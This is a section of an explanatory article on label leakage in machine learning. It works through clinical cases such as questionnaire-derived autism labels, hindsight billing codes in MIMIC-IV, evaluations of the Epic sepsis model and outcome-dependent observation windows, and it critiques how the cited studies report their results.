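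Apicella and colleagues make the shelf-code example harder by setting it in transductive learning, where the model only has to label a fixed set of cases that are already available. The library knows the genres of some of its books and wants to infer the rest. It does not need the model to work on future purchases.

In this setting, they accept some procedures that would normally count as leakage, such as averaging a feature over all the books, including those to be classified, because there are no other books on which the model might fail. They still count the shelf code as leakage because it reveals the genre.

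The no-time-machine rule does not settle this case because it relies on the label being determined after the prediction, and a book's genre existed before anyone shelved it. Under Rosset and colleagues' broader idea of legitimacy, whether the shelf code is acceptable depends on the library's goal. Using the code defeats the purpose if the library wants to know whether titles and authors reveal genre, but it is fine for restoring a lost genre list.

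Even then, a test may be misleading. Suppose the library has 10,000 books and knows the genres of 8,000, all of which are on genre shelves. Of the other 2,000, only 500 are on genre shelves, and the rest are in an unsorted storeroom because nobody has classified them. A test on some of the 8,000 would show 100% accuracy, but the shelf code would help with only a quarter of the books that need a genre. The task is transductive and the column is available, but the test score is too high because whether a book has a useful shelf code depends on whether someone already knew its genre.

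### Features that record an earlier judgement

The criteria conflict most over features that are available at prediction time but exist only because someone has already judged the case. One example is blood-pressure medication in the hypertension study, which passes the no-time-machine rule.

Using the drugs as features is a problem because the doctor may learn nothing new from the prediction. Apicella and colleagues count the drugs as leakage for a different reason. They see a circular dependency, in which the model cannot meaningfully use the features without already having the label. This goes too far, since a model can use a prescription without being given the diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan also class this study under illegitimate features in their list of affected research.

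A radiologist reading an X-ray also wants to know who ordered it and why. Lasko and colleagues see no reason, in general, why a model that can infer such things from its data shouldn't use them too. But they also list treatment for the condition being predicted as a source of leakage, and warn that predicting sepsis is less useful once the condition is clinically obvious.

The two positions are compatible if we judge a prediction by what it adds to what the doctor already knows. A radiologist combines the other doctor's suspicion with evidence from the image. A model that has learned only that doctors order certain tests when they suspect a disease would return only that suspicion, as a score. If the doctor treated the score as a second opinion, they would count the same suspicion twice.

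Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that avoiding leakage takes more nuance than the no-time-machine rule. They ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions. In the ordinary sense of these words, that means how often the model makes a prediction, from what point of view, and for whom the result is relevant. Their framework includes what Ramadan and colleagues call temporal label leakage, the use of inputs before they are available. But Davis and colleagues also describe some label leakage as appropriate, so they don't automatically rule out a feature because it leaks.

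An invented example shows why it matters which people a prediction is relevant for. Suppose 1,000 people have no recorded diagnosis of high blood pressure, and 100 of them will receive one within a year. Of these 100, 70 already take a blood-pressure drug, as do 90 of the other 900. Predicting the diagnosis from the drug column alone gives an AUROC of 0.80.

The column is legitimate and useful for a clinic that wants to complete its records, which could check the 160 people who take the drug and find 70 of the 100 missing diagnoses. A clinic that wants to warn people before they need treatment would gain nothing from finding those 70, because they are already being treated. It needs to find the 30 people who will receive a diagnosis among the 840 who do not take the drug. All 840 have the same value in the column, so its AUROC for them is 0.5.

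Deleting the column would not fully solve the second clinic's problem. The 70 treated people would still count as cases in the test, and other signs of treatment, such as frequent appointments, might help the model find them. Testing the model only on people who do not take the drug would give a more relevant score, because it leaves out people a doctor has already identified.

How often the model makes predictions can matter just as much. Suppose a hospital recalculates each patient's risk of death every morning, and on day 3 a doctor writes that a patient will now receive only comfort care. The note did not exist when the model ran on day 1, but it is available on day 4. Using it is still a problem. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a paper on clinical notes in critical care, describes such language as "a consequence of a decision already taken" and says that a model that detects it has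 learned nothing that anyone could change.

The same paper recommends checking that every note predates the prediction, and removing or flagging later text about such decisions. The comfort-care note would pass both checks on day 4. The paper also recommends reporting results without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay. This would exclude many such notes, but also the period when the warning signs under study are most likely to appear.

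Whether the day-4 model should use the note depends on who will act on the prediction. A manager planning beds for the coming week could reasonably include it, since the doctor's decision makes the forecast more accurate. A team looking for patients it can still save has less use for the note, because it identifies people whose doctors have already decided to stop trying to cure them.

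## The reverse case: labels computed from the features

In indirect label leakage, the label or someone's judgement of the case comes first and shapes a feature. In the reverse case, someone computes the label from features that the model also receives. Suppose the hospital replaces the label "died during the stay" with "high risk", which it assigns to every patient who is over 75 or arrives with blood oxygen below 90%. A model that has both features can score almost perfectly by learning the two cut-offs, without learning anything about who dies. Patient C, who died at 74 after arriving with blood oxygen of 91%, would count as low risk.

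### Reversing the arrow

Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, write a rule-derived label as

y = g(X_R)

X_R is the set of features that the rule g uses. In Definition 2, the assignment runs the other way, from label to feature. In medicine, labels often come from rules such as cut-offs on depression questionnaires and fixed thresholds that turn a wearable device's readings into sleep or heart-rhythm labels.

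The direction affects whether a model's test score will still apply once it is in use. Unlike the palliative-care code, age and blood oxygen are on file at prediction time, so the test score of a model that has learned the high-risk rule is a fair estimate of how often it will agree with the rule. It is a mistake, though, to present that agreement as skill at predicting something else, such as death.

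Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023) call this feature-to-target leakage in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*. In their example, an analyst groups similar cases into clusters and uses the cluster numbers as labels, so a classifier only has to reverse-engineer the clustering. Suppose a program splits 1,000 adults into two clusters by height. It will put the cutoff near the average, and a classifier given the heights will learn that cutoff, even if the heights have a single peak and no natural division.

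Sasse and colleagues still accept cluster numbers as labels for a model that will assign new cases to the same clusters. For example, a shop that has sorted its customers into groups may want to place new customers in those groups. High accuracy would then show that the model assigns cases correctly, but not that the groups mean anything outside the clustering program.

They use the same term for features that are available in training but missing when the model is used, such as radiologists' notes on the size and location of an abnormality in an image. These notes are closer to indirect label leakage, because the radiologists write them while deciding on the label. Dropping the notes fixes the radiology model, but the shop needs the features that define its clusters to place new customers.

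### Autism labels set by a questionnaire

Ben Ammar and Karamti audited two public datasets on which earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95%. One covers 1,054 toddlers whose parents answered the ten questions of a screening questionnaire, the Q-CHAT-10. The other covers 6,075 children, adolescents and adults and uses a related questionnaire, the AQ-10. Each answer counts as 0 or 1, and the total is the score. The label, which indicates whether a person has autistic traits, is computed from this score and was not assigned by a clinician.

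Ben Ammar and Karamti showed this with a cross-tabulation. They applied the suspected rule to every record and counted how often the result matched the published label.

| Group | Score | Label "yes" | Label "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers | 4 or more | 728 | 0 |
| Toddlers | 3 or less | 0 | 326 |
| Older group | 6 or more | 1,804 | 1,076 |
| Older group | 5 or less | 0 | 3,195 |

The rule fits all 1,054 toddler records and 82% of the records in the older group. Every exception is a high score with the label "no", and nobody with a score below 6 has the label "yes". A labelling rule can therefore produce a clear pattern in the data even when the analyst's version of it is not quite right.

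The method needs only a rule to test, not a trained model, and the rule often comes from the documentation. For example, *Sensorimotor integration, nutrition and gut microbiota in Ecuadorian autistic children* (2026), a research protocol, gives 6 as the usual cut-off for the AQ-10. The counts alone cannot show which column came first, but in this case the way the questionnaires work does.

### Three nested feature sets

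Ben Ammar and Karamti then merged the datasets into 7,129 records and trained models on three sets of features, each a subset of the one before. The table gives the five-fold cross-validation results for gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds, and is 1 when both are perfect.

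| Features | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, ten answers and demographics | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and demographics | 0.946 | 0.855 |
| Demographics only | 0.766 | 0.523 |

The demographic features were age, age group, sex, a history of jaundice and a family history of autism. More complex models did no better with these features. The best neural network reached 0.727, and Ben Ammar and Karamti conclude that the features, not the type of model, limited performance.

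The first two rows are hard to reconcile with the cross-tabulation. A model using the cut-offs of 4 and 6 would wrongly flag 1,076 people and have an F1 of 0.82, not 1.000. A true cut-off of 7 in the older group would explain the perfect F1 if all 1,076 had scored exactly 6. But then logistic regression should have come close to 1.000 from the ten answers and the age group. Without the score, every serious model stayed between 0.92 and 0.95. Ben Ammar and Karamti explain neither figure. Counting the labels at each score from 0 to 10, and checking that the answers add up to the score, would probably locate the discrepancy, which doesn't affect the toddler result.

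The AUROC of 0.766 overstates how much demographics reveal about individuals. In the toddler data 69% of the labels are positive, compared with 30% in the older group, so a model can score higher by recognizing which dataset a record came from. That information alone gives an AUROC of 0.61. When Ben Ammar and Karamti tested the groups separately, the AUROC was 0.615 for toddlers and 0.733 for the older group. In the merged data without either age feature, it was 0.536. They therefore treat 0.766 as an inflated upper bound.

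Removing the questionnaire from the features also doesn't change the label, which is still the questionnaire result. Even a sound estimate from demographics would describe how well they predict that result, not a diagnosis of autism.

### Why deleting the total score is not enough

The total adds nothing to the answers it came from. If a₁ to a₁₀ are a toddler's ten answers, the label is "yes" exactly when

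a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀ − 3.5 > 0

This rule is a weighted sum with a cut-off, which is the form logistic regression learns. If the total is deleted, the model can still compute it from the components.

Also deleting one of the answers helps little, because the missing answer matters only if the other nine add up to exactly 3. Suppose each answer is independently 1 with a probability of 43%, which gives about the same share of positive labels as in the toddler data. The other nine answers then add up to 3 for 23% of toddlers, and a model that guesses "no" for all of those is right for 90% of toddlers overall. Real answers tend to be correlated, which makes a missing one easier to guess.

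Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025), in *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, cut the same toddler questionnaire to four questions and still predicted the rule's result with an AUROC of 0.95. They call the task circular but acceptable, because they wanted a shorter questionnaire that would give the same result as the full one. The rule is the right thing to predict for that purpose.

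They also tested how well the result carried over to real diagnoses. The four-question model reached an AUROC of 0.96 on toddlers from Saudi Arabia, whose labels came from the same rule. It reached 0.85 on 252 toddlers in Poland, 135 of whom clinicians had diagnosed with autism after a full assessment. Changing the country did not lower the score in the Saudi test, which suggests that much of the drop in Poland came from changing the label. But the Polish children came from specialist centres, and the margin of error was wide (± 0.13), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

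The Polish test also shows that the answers are legitimate and quite good features for predicting a clinician's diagnosis. They are a problem only when the label was computed from them, so deleting them is the wrong fix if a better label is available.

A new label has to come from something other than the questionnaire answers. Sollis and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which Fadi Thabtah, who had published the toddler data, and colleagues replaced the questionnaire's labels with labels from a clustering program. Models then performed significantly better. That improvement would be expected because clustering groups similar answers together, so it isn't evidence that the new labels are closer to a diagnosis.

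### Laboratory values that define kidney disease

Doctors define chronic kidney disease as an abnormality of the kidneys' structure or function that lasts at least three months and matters for health. In practice they rely mainly on urine albumin and the estimated filtration rate, which a formula derives from blood creatinine, age and sex. A developer who deletes the filtration rate but keeps creatinine, age and sex makes the same mistake as one who deletes only the questionnaire total.

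*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies, and models that rely on such tests are common among the 122 that classified patients' current state, though the review gives no exact number. It also found that 60 studies used the same public dataset of 400 cases, so their near-perfect scores come largely from repeated experiments on the same patients. Studies that ranked features by importance often put creatinine and related measures near the top, which may only show that the model found part of the disease's definition, even if it looks like medical insight.

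The overlap is less complete than in the toddler data, because one blood test cannot show that an abnormality has lasted three months, and a diagnosis may draw on scans or other findings. The same values are legitimate features for predicting a different label. Creatinine measured today can help predict kidney failure in five years, because that outcome is not computed from today's test.

This kind of overlap is probably widespread. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (2021), a review of machine-learning studies in medicine, checked whether the outcome was defined without the features used to predict it. This was true of 90 of 152 newly developed models (59%). The reviewers found overlap in at most the other 41%, because some of those studies may not have reported enough to judge.

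### Steam traps without an independent label

A comparison of nested feature sets is harder to interpret when nobody knows the exact labelling rule. Malet, Kong and Aragonés (2026), in *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting*, studied steam traps, valves that let condensed water out of a pipe while holding back the steam. Temperature and ultrasound sensors at a pharmaceutical plant supplied 6,354 short stretches of readings. Rules based on the same sensors assigned each stretch to one of six conditions, such as "failed-open" or "short cycling", but the rules' original thresholds are lost.

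Malet and colleagues first removed the label fields, earlier predictions and the features closest to the rules. With the remaining 108 features, their best model agreed with 98.5% of the test labels. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each condition, was 0.88. When they removed 27 more suspect features, including temperature differences and measures of how often the valve cycled, the macro-F1 fell to 0.50.

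The drop may be because the 27 features had let the model reconstruct the rules. The features may also have held useful physical information, since a valve that is stuck open changes the temperature difference across it. Both explanations may apply to the same feature, and Malet and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate them without independent labels.

More experiments on the same table cannot measure how well the model detects faults. Let z be the true condition of a valve, which an engineer could find by opening it. The model is given only the features x and the label g(x_R), and every score compares its output with that label. If the engineer found different faults but the sensor readings stayed the same, z would change and every score would be identical.

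The size of the drop is also uncertain, because some of the fall from 0.88 to 0.50 may come from the way the score was calculated. Two of the six conditions, "normal" and "failed-closed", were reportedly absent from the test data. In the surviving code, an absent condition still enters the average, with an F1 of zero, if the model predicts it even once. One such prediction could lower a model's average from 0.88 over four conditions to about 0.70 over five. Malet and colleagues could not confirm which conditions entered the published averages.

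Malet and colleagues describe another research group that had engineers help label its steam traps and took apart some suspected faulty ones. Even a few dozen such inspections at the pharmaceutical plant would allow a direct test. If the 108-feature model identified the confirmed faults better than the 81-feature model, the 27 removed features would have carried real information about the valves. If the two did equally well, the larger model's higher score on the rule-based labels would have come mostly from reproducing the rules.

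## Records and treatments that reflect a known or suspected outcome

Many leaking features come from decisions by hospital staff rather than from a formula. Staff write a code, prescribe a drug or order a test because they know how a case ended or suspect how it will end, and the entry later becomes a column in a dataset. The earlier they make the entry, the harder it is to decide whether a model should use it. A model clearly shouldn't use a code that staff enter after a death to predict that death, but a blood test that a worried doctor orders at noon is already on file for a prediction at one o'clock.

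### Billing codes finished after discharge

Ramadan and colleagues describe a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors find appendicitis, the patient goes into septic shock, and several days later the patient's heart stops and they die. Early in the stay, the record could mention only the pain. The final list of billing codes would also include the later events. MIMIC-IV, the public Boston hospital database that Ramadan and colleagues used, keeps only this final list and does not record when each code was added.

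The logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, the boosted decision trees 0.973, and the random forest 0.971. All three used only diagnoses, yet they did better than published models for the same database that also used many other parts of the health record. It would be surprising if diagnoses alone forecast death better than fuller records, so the diagnoses were probably recorded with hindsight.

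In logistic regression, each code multiplies the odds of death by a fixed factor, its odds ratio. The factor was 220 for cardiac arrest, 113 for brain death and 98 for palliative care. If a patient's other codes imply a 1% risk of death (odds of 1 to 99), adding the palliative-care code makes the odds 98 to 99, a risk of about 50%. Palliative care was also the most important feature in the random forest, and a do-not-resuscitate order was the most important in the boosted trees. Staff usually enter these two codes when doctors already think death is likely.

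Some influential codes had no obvious connection with death. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea, for example, ranked 17th in the boosted trees. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff may document such minor conditions when a patient is stable, so the code signals a low risk. If so, a code can reveal the outcome because its presence depends on whether staff had time to record it.

Other codes describe facts that doctors could have known in time. A ruptured abdominal aneurysm (odds ratio 31) or a bleed in the brain (26) is often the reason for the admission, even if the code is recorded later. Chronic conditions such as diabetes are usually known from earlier visits. Part of the 0.976 therefore reflects legitimate information.

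The study does not show how large that part is, because Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on only the diagnoses known at admission. The published result is compatible with such a model reaching 0.85, in which case hindsight added about 0.13, or 0.95, in which case it added less than 0.03.

Such a comparison would be hard with this database, which has no dated list of each patient's known problems. US billing records can flag a condition as present on admission, but staff assign the flag after coding the stay. Codes from earlier admissions would work for returning patients if nobody revised them later. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored a value.

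They also checked how often published models use these codes. They ranked studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, by citations per year and read down the list until they had 100 prediction studies. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the current admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnostic codes from that same admission. The documentation of both databases warns against doing so.

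The 40% includes every study that used the codes, whether or not its results depended on them. A study whose model used codes only for diabetes and other chronic illnesses would count the same as one whose model used the code for brain death. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, which outsiders are less able to check, but acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

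### Treatment by people who know

Treatments can reveal an outcome even when their dates are correct. In the hypertension study, a doctor might have prescribed a drug in November but not entered the diagnosis until February. A model run in January would correctly predict a "new" case that the doctor had recognized two months earlier.

The five drugs among that model's six most important features were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan. Ye and colleagues discussed demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness as important predictors, but none of these ranked near the top. The ranking was in an appendix, so a reader of the main text could easily have missed how much the model used treatment.

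The ranking does not show how much the drugs contributed to the AUROC of 0.870. The drugs also treat other conditions, such as heart failure, so a prescription does not prove that someone has high blood pressure. The critics asked Ye and colleagues to fix the problem and publish a new AUROC. The journal invited the corresponding author to reply but received no response.

The critics' own test was a clearer case. Mechanical ventilation helped the model predict admission to intensive care, and removing that column lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64, eliminating almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

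The AUROC was a moderate 0.76 even with the leak, so a search for implausibly good results would have missed it. The critics say that no statistical method can reveal leakage, and they recommend working out how each feature relates to the outcome over time.

### Sepsis scores before and after doctors act

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software that warns of sepsis. One of the most common programs comes from Epic, which sells electronic health record systems. Its first version was a form of logistic regression that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its features included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis.

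In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested whether the score was useful before doctors reacted. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which (4.9%) involved sepsis. The label came from formal criteria, such as signs of organ dysfunction. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered at least one relevant test or treatment before the patient met those criteria.

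Kamran and colleagues looked for orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (tests for bacteria) and lactate tests (which can indicate that organs lack oxygen). They then calculated the AUROC several times, each time discarding all scores after a particular event. They used each patient's highest remaining score to represent the whole stay.

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
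| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before an order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Before an order for a lactate test or blood culture | 0.49 |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

The study's abstract gives the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, which compares scores from before the sepsis criteria were met with scores from before any of the four orders. The University of Michigan's press release, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, and Becker's Hospital Review's news report, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, give 53%, which comes from the blood-culture window.

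The news report also states that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, which misreads the AUROC as a share of patients instead of pairs. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 79% of sepsis cases when Kamran and colleagues included all scores, 38% when they included only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 20% when they included only scores from before any order. In this last analysis, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients.

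The drop may also occur because the model has less information of every kind early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on file when they met the criteria, but 22 when staff placed the first of the four orders. Kamran and colleagues therefore divided the patients into five groups by the amount of data available. In every group, the score performed worse before the first order, although the gap narrowed as the amount of data grew.

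They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 between the same two windows, from 0.60 to 0.51, which is more than half of the Epic model's 0.15 drop. The remaining 0.06 may reflect the Epic model's reliance on doctors' suspicions, but the two models differ in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate.

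According to Becker's Hospital Review, an Epic spokesperson responded by citing patient outcomes from studies of the same model in hospitals with other workflows. In those studies, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower and patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, with no increase in antibiotic use. An alert could produce such benefits even if the score adds no new information, for example by prompting a doctor to act on a suspicion sooner.

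But the evidence for the benefits is weak. The 44% matches a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, which used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider that study at high risk of bias. If staff became more alert to sepsis after the change, they may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no additional patients survived. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

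*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest value matches Kamran and colleagues' result for their strictest window, and the highest matches that of Cull and colleagues, who took their labels from diagnostic codes. Much of the range may therefore come from how researchers defined sepsis and which scores they counted, not from differences between hospitals.

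### The newer version of the Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and each health system can train it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

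The second version did better than the first at every site, including before doctors' first orders. For the sepsis cases it caught, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the site. This is good evidence that the newer model's predictions do more than reflect doctors' suspicions. False alarms are still common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

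The label makes the result harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. Infection counts as suspected if staff order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized would count as a negative case. A model can do well on this label by predicting which patients doctors will soon suspect of having an infection. That is useful, but it does not show that the model finds patients doctors would miss.

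The alerts may also have affected the labels, because the hospitals were already using the new version. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing kidneys but no infection. The patient would then meet the definition, and the false alarm would count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new version, which makes a large effect unlikely. All four health systems had also used alerts from the first version.

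Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version without showing clinicians the scores. They studied 198,494 visits and stays in nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they kept only scores from before an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But it dropped to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate test.

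They conclude that the model's performance did not degrade significantly before doctors recognized sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. The model may rely on lactate tests or on other things that happen around the same time, or the filter may have changed which patients they were comparing. Average precision across thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38 as the AUROC fell, which can happen when a larger share of the remaining patients have sepsis.

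Other figures in the study make the second explanation plausible. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 even without the filter. If the lactate filter mainly left patients who were ill enough to need the test, the task would have been harder for any model. Comparing the AUROC with and without the later scores, among patients who had a lactate test, would distinguish between the two explanations.

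Mixing emergency visits with hospital stays also makes it risky to compare these results with the 0.47 for the first version, since Kamran and colleagues studied only inpatients. Wong and colleagues' comparison of the two versions is more reliable because it used the same patients for both.

A 2026 study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, looked at outcomes instead of AUROC. It covered 86,884 hospital stays in one health system before clinicians could see Epic's scores and 14,254 stays afterwards. Of the later patients, 1.21% died, compared with the 1.82% predicted by models trained on the earlier period. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted. But the later period lasted only four months, from August to December, and had no concurrent comparison group, so any other change in patients or care could be mistaken for an effect of the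 software.

### Predicting outcomes from orders alone

Epic's model uses both measurements of the patient and records of what doctors did. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tried to find out how well the records of doctors' actions could predict outcomes on their own. They distinguish data that exist because a clinician decided something, such as an unusual order for a blood test at 3 a.m., from measurements of the patient's body, such as the test's result.

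They cite an earlier finding about white blood cell counts to show how informative such decisions can be. On average, patients with abnormal counts were more likely to survive three years than patients whose normal counts came from tests at unusual hours. A test at an unusual hour can be a sign that a doctor was worried, and a normal result does not always mean the worry was unfounded.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used billing data on 42.9 million hospital stays at 973 US hospitals. The data listed each chargeable item on the first day, such as a chest X-ray, two blood cultures or an aspirin tablet. A model's inputs showed that a patient had a troponin test, which doctors use to look for a heart attack, but not the result. The inputs also included the patient's demographic details and facts about the admission, such as whether it was an emergency. The comparison figures come from published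 models that used full health records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

| Outcome | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of about a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues regard these results as close, especially since their models had several disadvantages. The data included only the date of each charge, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed half an hour of information, compared with 24 hours in the published models. The team also trained one model for all 973 hospitals, whereas the published models were tuned to individual hospitals.

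For deaths, the AUROC rises from 0.89 to 0.95 with full records, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly falls by more than half, from 11% to 5%. Some of this improvement may come from the longer observation time and the different hospitals.

The experiment also does not show that models with full records rely on doctors' decisions. A very ill patient has abnormal vital signs and receives many tests, so two models could predict death with similar scores, one using the vital signs and the other using the tests. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude only that a model with a score similar to theirs may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that its developers should have to show otherwise. They suggest treating their results as a minimum that a model must exceed before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

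The meaning of an order depends on the context. In a further test, a model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than the model trained on everyone. Most patients diagnosed with a heart attack receive a standard set of treatments, so a departure from it is a sign that something is different about the patient.

Flags for missing measurements can reflect doctors' decisions even when a model's inputs include no orders. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues gave their sepsis models measurements such as heart rate and blood values, plus a flag for each one that showed whether it was missing. If staff run a blood test only when they are worried about a patient, its flag indicates whether they were worried. The AUROC was 0.84 on the US intensive-care data used for training and 0.67 on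 data from Berlin. The researchers note that such flags may reflect local habits, but their study does not show how much of the drop the flags caused.

### When an order is a legitimate feature

Like the blood-pressure drugs, orders on file at prediction time satisfy the no-time-machine rule. They also contain real information, since an experienced doctor may notice things that no instrument records. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* warns that removing every pattern that depends on local practice could have a "disastrous effect" on performance, because such patterns are probably everywhere in clinical data.

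Many people who use a prediction also don't know what the doctor suspects. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think models based on charges could help hospitals plan staffing and give patients an estimate of their prognosis. They also suggest comparing a model of doctors' actions with one that reads scans. If the doctor's orders after a lung scan imply a low risk but the second model predicts a high risk from the scan, someone should review the case. This comparison works only if the first model's data still reflect the doctor's judgement.

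For the doctor who placed the orders, though, such a score adds nothing and can mislead. Suppose the doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. A model that has learned from orders still gives a high risk score. If the doctor trusts the score and orders more tests, the new orders may raise it again. They would also create a pattern of orders that was not in the model's training data.

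As with the comfort-care note, whether orders belong in a model depends on who will use the prediction. Even for an early warning, an evaluator can change which predictions count instead of deleting orders from the model, as Kamran and colleagues did with the Epic model. This approach directly measures what a doctor could have gained from the model, and it also works for a commercial model that only the company can retrain.

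Their method uses orders as a sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, but they are not always a reliable one. In the Michigan data, 38% of the lactate orders came from order sets, standard bundles that a doctor can request with one click, so some may not reflect a specific concern about sepsis. When they don't, the method discards predictions that could have helped. A doctor may also have been worried for an hour before ordering anything, in which case the method counts predictions that came too late.

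### Observation windows that depend on the outcome

The way a dataset is built can also leak the outcome, regardless of what doctors do. In the earlier example, "days since admission" leaked the label because records ended at the event for positive cases and at discharge for everyone else. With those cutoffs, events that typically happen shortly before discharge, such as taking a patient off a ventilator, also reveal the label.

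Do and colleagues measured how such windows affect a test score. For patients without sepsis, they first used the end of the available data as the end point, which was discharge or the seventh day in intensive care. They then repeated the test with matched end points, pairing each patient without sepsis with a random sepsis patient whose onset came no later than the end of the data for the patient without sepsis. If the sepsis patient's onset came 20 hours after admission, the other patient's record also ended at 20 hours.

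They did this for three common ways of scoring a model:

- A fixed-horizon test uses one prediction per patient, six hours before the end point.
- A continuous test uses every hourly prediction and asks whether sepsis began within the next six hours.
- A peak-score test uses each patient's highest score.

On the US data, matching lowered the AUROC by 0.14 in the fixed-horizon test and by 0.06 in the continuous test. Do and colleagues attribute this to patients usually being stable just before they leave intensive care. Without matching, the fixed-horizon test compares patients about to develop sepsis with patients about to move to an ordinary ward. On the Berlin data, matching made little difference to either test.

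Matching had the opposite effect on the peak-score test, where it raised the AUROC by 0.04 on the US data and 0.08 on the Berlin data. A longer record offers more chances for a high score. Suppose a model's scores are pure noise, independent from hour to hour. If a sepsis patient has m scores and another patient has n, the highest of all m + n scores is equally likely to be any one of them. The chance that it belongs to the sepsis patient is

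m / (m + n)

With 5 scores for each sepsis patient and 15 for everyone else, a useless model would have an AUROC of 0.25 instead of 0.5. In practice, scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the effect is much smaller.

This affects how to read the Epic results, because Kamran and colleagues also used peak scores. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, which is enough time for about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis never meet the criteria, so that rule doesn't end their records before discharge. Their median stay was 86 hours, or about 258 scores. The 0.62 may therefore understate how well the model separated the two groups at comparable times. This could also explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5 in the strictest window.

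The 0.87 for whole stays probably has the opposite bias. Sepsis patients stayed for a median of 268 hours, so they had about three times as many chances to get a high score as the other patients. Some of the drop from 0.87 to 0.62 may come from this change in bias, as well as from the loss of information after onset. The comparison between the Epic model and the simpler model without orders is less vulnerable to such bias because Kamran and colleagues tested both on the same windows.

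Window length may also contribute to the differences in AUROC between hospitals in the newer study. The median stay for patients without sepsis was about five hours at the two sites with the highest AUROCs (0.90 and 0.92), and between 17 and 24 hours at the other two (0.82 and 0.85). Wong and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to more complex patients and later onset of sepsis. Four sites are too few to separate these explanations.

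A dataset builder can avoid outcome-dependent windows by using the same prediction times for everyone. For example, the model could run at 8 a.m. each day for every patient who is still in the hospital and has not yet developed sepsis, with the label showing whether sepsis begins in the next 24 hours. A patient who develops it on the afternoon of the third day would contribute two negative rows and one positive one. A patient who goes home on the fifth day without sepsis would contribute a negative row for each morning.

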